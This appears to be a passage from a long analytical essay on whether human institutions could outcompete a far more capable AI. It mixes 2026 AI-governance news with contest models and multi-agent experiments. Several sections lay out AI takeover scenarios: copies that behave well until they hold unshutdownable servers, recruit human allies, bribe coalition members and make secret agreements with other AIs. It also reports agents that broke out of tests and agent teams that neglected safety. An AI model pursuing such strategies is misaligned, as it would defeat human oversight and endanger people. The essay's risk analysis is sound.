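A second task, speeding up a piece of code, gives clearer evidence that the members helped one another. None of the five made any real progress alone, but together they cut the running time by 11.1% in one version of the task and 8.3% in another. The 122-billion model cut it by 30.5% in the first version but not at all in the second. With only one run of each, luck could account for much of these differences.

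*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar gain on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a computer can check, such as a word limit. One model pointed out violations and the others corrected their answers. The paper reports a score 5.81 percentage points above the best single model, at a lower cost than GPT-5.4, a large model from OpenAI.

Teams of weak models still perform far worse than the strongest systems. The five small models earned medals in 4 of the 22 machine-learning competitions, or 18%. The best systems built on leading models earn them in up to 80%, though they run for 12 to 24 hours per attempt and cost far more. With good scoring, a team of weak models can outperform a model several times their size, but the opponents in these tests were only moderately stronger.

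### What games and benchmarks leave out

In chess, each side starts with 16 pieces and makes one move at a time, so the 143,000 people who played Carlsen gained no extra pieces or moves from their numbers. Outside games, a large coalition's main advantage is often that it has more territory, money or machines. The matches therefore provide little evidence about contests in which the weaker side has most of the resources, as the allies did against Napoleon in late 1813.

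The rules also protect the weaker side. Kasparov could read his opponents' forum, but he could not bribe Krush, shut the forum down or make a separate deal with half the voters. The crowds also had a day or so to discuss each move. A group that must answer within seconds has no time to vote, and a faster opponent could act several times while the group was still talking.

Most tests of language models have no opponent. The medical questions stay the same however the models answer, whereas Libratus changed its strategy every night. A single experimenter also chooses the models in a team, pays for every answer and decides how to combine the answers. A coalition of firms or governments would first have to agree on who does each of these things.

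## Whether governments and companies act together on AI

Any coalition against a far more capable AI would have to include the companies that build such systems and the governments that regulate them. In late 2026, several of these companies and governments made agreements or proposals about how companies build and test AI. These show how much likely coalition members will sacrifice for a common purpose while they compete with one another. None involves a contest with an AI, so they do not show how human institutions would perform in one.

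### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

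The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord and that it contained no penalties or timetable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

The six companies accepted a timetable later, when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "aim" to hold a board review by that date, according to the White House statement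 in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates make it easier to spot a company that does nothing, because anyone can ask in January for the name of its auditor. A company that does little will be harder to spot, because each company hires its own auditor and none of the dates is a deadline for finishing the audit. A company that chose a lenient auditor would save money and could release models sooner. It would risk its reputation and the government's goodwill only if someone noticed the leniency.

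Rivals may each be willing to be careful if all the others are, but they also need to know what counts as careful. The government has a separate framework for evaluating models, which it reviewed in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. According to Fortune's *‘Baffling’* (2026), the White House would not publish it.

Companies have been more open about some of their failures. Before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached computer systems outside the test. Such reports help every developer but embarrass the company that makes them. In October, the task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

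### Offers to slow down

Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

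Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei warned that parts of the second step would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law generally makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.

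Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably. However, they gave up nothing by approving, and the accord they joined later that month did not limit the pace of development.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly developers could use each new model to build the next. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has also taken some steps voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

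The law Amodei wants would require Anthropic and its rivals to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of that time. Free-riding theory predicts this kind of gap.

OpenAI also wants to slow down, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

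Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with the company's own figures and an offer to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. So the two companies agree that limits would be useful but disagree about how to measure them. Until they agree on a measure, neither can tell whether the other is keeping to a limit.

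### Why a company might keep racing

Promises to slow down may be too weak, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two developers each gain 20 in safety if both slow down, and nothing if either one races. If only one races, it also takes 30 in sales from the other. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain nothing.

A penalty of more than 10 would make it worthwhile for a developer to slow down if the other developer also did. The penalty would have to exceed 30 to make slowing down worthwhile even if the other developer raced. If evaluators caught only half of all breaches, both figures would double. Amodei's embedded evaluators therefore matter even if they never stop a model's release, because better detection lets smaller penalties work.

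Amodei also relies on rewards. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, since only a company with good practices attracts the recruits. It probably works better for persuading companies to adopt practices that are visible and fairly easy than for persuading them to give up months of progress.

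Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay. Parekh cites a report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and investors might react differently if Anthropic waited 90 days and its rivals did not.

Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. If everyone slows down equally, Anthropic keeps its lead, so the proposal may serve its commercial interests. That is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but the limits could still be useful.

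### The encryption findings

The clearest case of two rivals acting together is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. Fortune's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) calls the statement rare. Researchers at the two companies had separately used their own models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

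The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also moved up their own switch to the newer standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

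The statement describes what each company is doing but gives outsiders no way to check it. A company that stopped cooperating and published first could win scientific credit, but it would also endanger its own systems and customers and anger the government. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had strong private reasons to cooperate. Their cooperation shows that they can coordinate quickly, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would give up a commercial advantage for the common good.

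The two companies do not want to slow this line of research. They argue that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway and note that "American labs are not the only research labs". Opponents of a slowdown in AI make a similar argument about China.

### The United States and China

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. A warning that an AI has escaped its developer's control could help both countries, but the country where it escaped might prefer to keep the incident secret. Neither government has announced any right to inspect the other's laboratories.

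Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has therefore bound itself to limit what it builds, and neither would break a published term by defecting.

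Amodei's plan and those of his critics all depend on China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would keep American controls on exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough, because he expects making AI very safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would first pause AI research to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

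They disagree about how long a partial coalition can delay the most advanced AI. A group of developers that slows down delays that AI only until the nearest outsider catches up. If the outsider is one month behind, a six-week stop causes a one-month delay, and the group loses its lead. The same limit applies to Anthropic among American companies and to the United States among countries.

A dispute about copying bears on the size of that lead. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026)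 reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

Copying is a form of free-riding and makes trust harder, but it could also make a slowdown more effective. Copying a model through distillation requires access to its outputs, so if American developers released new models more slowly, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees copying as the main reason for China's recent gains, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If copying is the main reason, China would slow down to some extent whenever the United States did.

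### A network for testing AI

A wider group of governments cooperates on the narrower task of testing advanced AI models. In 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together the public bodies that do this testing. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that reflects its members' work. They compare methods and run joint tests, such as trials of AI agents in several languages.

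Membership doesn't give a government power over another country's companies, and nobody checks how much each member contributes. A government could cut its own testing budget and use other members' methods for free, but it would gain little because it would lose the expertise to judge the models its citizens use.

The network's modest aims may explain why the United States can belong to it while opposing anything stronger. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation argued for AI sovereignty and "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

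### Which tasks need everyone

How much the absent firms and governments matter depends on the task, because members' efforts combine under different impact functions.

| Task | Closest impact function | Who can spoil the result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw or a defence | Best-shot | Nobody, once one finder shares it |
| Keeping a dangerous method secret | Weakest-link | Anyone who leaks or rediscovers it |
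| Protecting models from theft | Weakest-link | The least careful holder |
| Slowing the most advanced AI | Weakest-link | Any developer close to the front |
| Paying for safety research | Summation | No single member, though each can give less |

The encryption episode involves both of the first two tasks. Either company's discovery would have been enough to warn the government, so the second mainly served as confirmation. Now that both companies know how the attack works, both have to keep it secret, though a third laboratory could still find it independently.

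A single careless company can greatly reduce a group's chance of preventing model theft. Suppose that six companies hold equally powerful models and that each has a 95% chance of keeping its model safe for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all six succeed is 74%. If one company's chance is only 70%, the figure falls to 54%. Raising the other five from 95% to 99% would bring it back to 67%, while raising the careless one to 95% would restore it to 74%. The careful companies would therefore do better to help the weakest one than to improve their own defences, even though it is a competitor. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and also run other companies' models in their data centres, so their absence from the accord matters more for preventing theft than for research.

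The weakest-link rule also makes conditional offers look more reasonable. A developer that says it will slow down only if others do may want an excuse to race, but it may also recognise that slowing down alone achieves little. Both motives lead to the same behaviour until someone offers a limit that would bind all the leading developers and that evaluators could check.

Safety research is the task most exposed to ordinary free-riding, because companies can use any method a rival publishes. The accord commits its signatories to controls and audits but doesn't specify how much they must spend on research. Like NATO members, companies get some private return on their spending, because customers avoid models that misbehave. Companies are most likely to underfund research that would make every company's future systems safer without improving anything they can sell now.

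## Arguments over whether human institutions could match a far more capable AI

Writers on AI safety disagree about who would win a conflict between an AI and human institutions. Some expect a sufficiently capable AI to defeat every human institution combined, while others expect institutions to keep any AI too weak to try.

### The case that the AI side would win

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems worked together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. He defines defeat as the AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

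Karnofsky's main argument holds even if the AI is no cleverer than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run many copies. He assumes training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and each copy needs 10^14 a second. The company could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

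The starting number depends heavily on these assumptions, which Karnofsky adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra for a human-level AI arriving around 2036. If training took a thousandth as many operations and each copy needed the same computing power to run, the company could start with only about 300,000 copies.

People could try switching off the computers, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have servers that nobody can shut down. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment, and those allies could rent property and servers in their own names. From there, the AIs could develop weapons or break into other computer systems. He doesn't think keeping AI scarce would remove the danger, because one escaped AI could copy itself onto spare computers and would face little competition for them.

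The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses AI more capable than people in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, summarises the three forms he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take.

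Each form of superintelligence affects a contest differently. Speed raises the ability ratio, A, because an AI that works ten times as fast does ten hours' work in one. Ten people can match it only if they can divide the task. In the guide's example, ten people searching the internet for a single fact would find it only slightly sooner than one person would. A collective superintelligence is itself a coalition, so it may have trouble coordinating. Quality is the hardest advantage to offset with numbers, because ordinary attempts may not be enough, however many there are.

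Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more certain of the outcome. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter called "We'd Lose", and its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the book's fictional example, in which an AI explores many routes to power and then releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild. The AI in this story can win without outmatching humanity's total strength, because any one method that the defenders fail to stop is enough.

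A fictional example can show how an AI might win but not how likely that is. A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make AI share human goals, what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists, and whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Only the last concerns the contest itself, so people who think humanity would lose might still expect safety research to prevent the contest.

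### The case that institutions could hold

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that an AI's intelligence does not automatically give it power. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe.

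In contest terms, an AI with great ability but few resources has little strength, and human institutions could limit its power with methods that engineers already use. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. A system would also have to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

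Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that A would be large, because people can use AI too. They concede that a person adds almost nothing to a chess program, but consider chess unusual because speed matters so much. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and people are already close to the limit.

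Their case is most persuasive for ordinary business, where a company that deploys erratic AI loses customers. They exclude military AI, which could give a hostile system weapons it would otherwise have to acquire. The argument also relies on almost every operator of a powerful system limiting what that system can access, even when a competitor profits from giving its own AI more freedom.

Deception is another difficulty. Karnofsky imagines an AI that behaves well while waiting for an opportunity, and such an AI would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can also help detect deception and that developers can examine a system's internal workings. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens thinks they are deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct.

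The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, questions whether the AI would be the only superintelligence in the contest. In his view, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. Human institutions do achieve things that no individual could, but *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can react to a theft at once, but only because the company worked out its procedures in advance. An AI that did something unforeseen could act many times before an institution decided how to respond.

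In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that humanity would need AI of its own to defend against a "rogue" AI. He proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments but independent of them. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep many of them secret from everyone else, so that outsiders relying on published research would be behind. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. If one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have several systems at least as capable.

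Sharing would keep A close to 1, so a few allies could be enough. If each of five laboratories independently has a 5% chance of producing a rogue AI, the chance of at least one is 23%, but the chance that rogue systems outnumber safe ones is only about 0.1%. A single laboratory far ahead of everyone else would have a 5% chance of producing a rogue AI that nothing could match. The five laboratories would have more accidents than the single one, but far fewer that they could not contain.

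This advantage disappears if the laboratories make the same mistake. If there were a 5% chance of one flaw making all five systems dangerous, the network would be no safer than the single laboratory. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue different approaches, which would help, but sharing discoveries tends to make their systems more alike. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so the defensive systems could go rogue too.

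### What the disagreement is about

The contest models help to separate the points in dispute.

| Quantity | What would favour the AI side | What would favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Ability ratio (A) | Much greater speed, or insight that people lack | People with AI tools of similar ability |
| Group size (n) | Few institutions resist | Most governments and companies resist |
| Cost curvature (a) | The AI can buy more computing power at a constant price | The AI runs short of computers, electricity or human helpers |
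| Substitutability (γ) | One careless member can undo the others' work | Members' different skills reinforce one another |
| Decisiveness (r) | The abler side nearly always wins | Luck often outweighs ability |
| Prize | The AI can offer some members a separate deal | Every member loses if the AI wins |

No contest of this kind has taken place, so there are no measured values to enter. A single value of A would also be misleading, because the same AI might be a thousand times as able as a person at finding software flaws but less able at guarding a building.

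Narayanan and Kapoor claim that chance limits forecasting and persuasion, which amounts to saying that r is low for those tasks. A low r would help a weaker coalition in any single contest, but it is dangerous for a side that must win every time. A coalition ten times as strong as the AI would win a single contest 76% of the time at r = 0.5, but would win ten in a row only 6% of the time. At r = 3, it would win all ten 99% of the time.

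The two camps also assume different conditions for success. Karnofsky's AIs need only one hidden base, so the authorities have to find every base. Narayanan and Kapoor describe several layers of protection that an attack has to get through. If five independent safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, a single attempt succeeds about 0.03% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 96%.

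A large population of copies could make that many attempts, but the early failures would probably alert people and lead them to shut the system down. Karnofsky's AIs mostly avoid isolated attacks for this reason. Layers of protection are therefore most useful when people notice failed attempts and act on them quickly.

### Survival as a public prize

If an AI threatened everyone, survival would be a public prize, which favours the coalition. With quadratic costs, 100 members can match an AI ten times as able as each of them even if they free-ride.

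That figure assumes all the members recognise the danger. If only a quarter did and the rest made no effort, the coalition would need 400 members. Members who thought the threat was exaggerated would also make less effort. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to civil wars, in which people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together.

The AI could also buy off members one at a time. In the example with 100 members and a prize worth 100, each member's effort costs 0.125 and raises that member's expected prize by 0.25, for a net gain of 0.125. A selfish member would stop in return for a payment slightly above that net gain. The AI would gain about 0.25 from the member's absence, so it could afford the payment. The other 99 members would together lose about 25, far more than either party to the deal would gain.

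The coalition could outbid the AI or punish members who made deals with it, but only if the coalition knew about the deals. A promise of survival would be harder to counter than a payment, because a government that expected to survive either way would have much less reason to fight. Members would have to believe the promise, though, and an AI that had already won would be under little pressure to keep it.

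Some members of a human coalition might help the AI by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which everyone wants the common good and any member can take a risky step alone. They show that if each member relies on their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best for the group. Suppose 100 institutions each have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to give an AI control of its own servers. If they judge independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make this mistake.

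### One AI or many copies

The parity calculations treat the AI as a single contestant, but Karnofsky describes a large population of copies. If m copies each have ability A, value victory equally and choose the efforts that are best for the group, each exerts as much effort as a lone contestant would. The group is then equivalent to one contestant with ability mA.

Suppose there are 100 copies, each ten times as able as a person, and that everyone on both sides values victory equally and has quadratic costs. If the members of each side add their efforts together, the number of people needed for parity is:

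| | People coordinate fully | People decide separately |
|---|---|---|
| Copies coordinate fully | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Copies decide separately | 100 | 10,000 |

Copies of an AI free-ride just as people do if they decide separately. A hundred copies are then only ten times as strong as one, instead of a hundred times. Coordination therefore matters a great deal to both the humans and the AI.

Few people would face such a contest entirely alone, because they belong to states, companies and other institutions. The same model can estimate what these are worth. Suppose that 5 billion people divide into equal groups. Each group gives the effort that is best for its own members and takes no account of the benefit to other groups. With quadratic costs, humanity could then match the following numbers of fully coordinated copies of human ability:

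| How 5 billion people organise | Copies they can match |
|---|---|
| As one group | 5 billion |
| In two blocs | 3.5 billion |
| In 200 states | 354 million |
| In 10,000 organisations | 50 million |
| As separate individuals | 71,000 |

Two hundred well-organised states would be slightly stronger than Karnofsky's first 300 million AI copies. If the copies were ten times as able as people, the states could match only 35 million of them. Organising people into states makes humanity 5,000 times as strong as it would be if everyone decided separately, and uniting the states would multiply that strength by another 14.

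These results illustrate the model and do not predict a real conflict, because real states are unequal and never mobilise everyone perfectly. The calculation also assumes that twice as many workers produce twice as much strength, which may be false for research. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. If bad organisation or harder problems reduced the value of extra scientists, they could also reduce the value of extra copies of an AI.

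### How well AI agents cooperate

Copies of an AI might coordinate better than people because they could have the same goals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman studies a related case, software that imitates individual human brains. He argues that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such copies would rarely free-ride because they would not put their own interests first.

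Current AI agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks, do not cooperate nearly so well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

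A manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team.

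Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The agents in teams mostly kept to their assigned parts, and none was assigned to check the whole job. This resembles free-riding, but the agents were not saving themselves effort at the team's expense.

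Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The experiment covered only Anthropic models.

Identical agents can also fail because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents had a last chance to submit their jobs. One server could complete six jobs and the other two, so the group could finish eight. In 24 groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, the agents learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure and that the recovery would last. Every agent in these groups chose that server, so each group finished six jobs and left the smaller server idle.

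Each agent was trying to complete its own job, so this did not test copies with a common goal. But the problem arose partly because the agents had the same information and reasoned about it in the same way. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, made their choices more varied and increased the number of completed jobs. A group of copies might solve such problems easily once it noticed them.

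*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In one set of tests, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a limited overnight computing budget, and each had an agent to submit jobs. Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the possible value, while a single agent serving everyone completed 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

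Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. About 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. The average number of active agents per team therefore fell from 2.6 to 1.6, an extreme case of the group-size paradox. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the average number of active agents rose from 3.3 to 4. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole change.

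Adding a leader improved the Claude teams at every size, and teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when their leader was told to put the most valuable jobs first. In a separate test of booking urgent medical appointments, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent.

These failures would give little reassurance to a coalition facing an AI that could organise its own copies. The sepsis teams neglected safety but did better on cost, and safety would not matter to a hostile AI. Agents can evidently cooperate well on some difficult tasks. Paliskara and colleagues cite simulated companies in which teams of agents were more effective than single agents, though less faithful to their developers' intentions. They also note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations,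 which describe how fluids move.

### AI systems on the human side

The agents in *Worse Together* are more like the AI systems a human coalition would use than like copies of a single adversary. Each government or company would probably use its own systems to pursue its own interests. The experiments suggest that these systems could interfere with one another or leave urgent work undone, even if each did what its owner wanted. A common leader might solve much of the problem, but the coalition's members would first have to agree to give that leader authority.

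Using AI also risks strengthening the adversary. Some people hope that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will protect everyone. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs had goals that differed from humans' and were willing to cooperate with one another, because the systems people relied on for defence would then join the adversary.

Suppose that people have a strength of 600, their AI systems 400 and a hostile AI 300, with r = 1. If the AI systems are loyal, the coalition wins 77% of the time. If they change sides, their strength is added to the hostile AI's, and people win 46% of the time. Without any AI systems, people would win 67% of the time. Using them therefore improves people's chances only if the systems are more than 67% likely to stay loyal.

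A weaker coalition has less to lose by relying on AI. If people had a strength of only 100, they would win 25% of the time alone, 62.5% with loyal AI systems and 12.5% if the systems changed sides. Using the systems would then improve their chances if the systems were more than 25% likely to be loyal. A coalition that waits until it is desperate may therefore have to rely on AI it would have been wise to refuse earlier. Both calculations assume that people can choose not to use AI, which would be difficult if their economies and armies already depended on it.

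Using AI systems from different developers could reduce the danger. Suppose the coalition with a human strength of 600 uses two AI systems, each with a strength of 200 and a 75% chance of staying loyal. If their decisions are independent, both change sides only 6% of the time, compared with 25% for a single system with a strength of 400. The average chance of winning is the same in both cases, but the coalition is much less likely to lose all its AI strength when it uses two systems.

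However, separate AI systems might not decide independently. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes Yudkowsky's expectation that advanced AIs would make agreements to avoid fighting. Ideally, they would read one another's code and adopt shared goals that gave each as much as it could expect to win by fighting. Such an agreement would avoid the later fight among allies over the prize, which makes many alliances unattractive in theory. Humans would be left out unless they had something to offer or could prevent the agreement.

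The blog's author doubts that it would work exactly this way, because AIs may not have goals that can be written down exactly and may deceive one another about their code. An AI that cannot verify a rival's promises has the same reason as a weak human ally to fear what will happen after they win. The coalition would therefore benefit from making it hard for AI systems to reach secret agreements, for example by controlling how they communicate. But its own systems also have to share information to defend it, and the adversary could use any of those channels to send them an offer.
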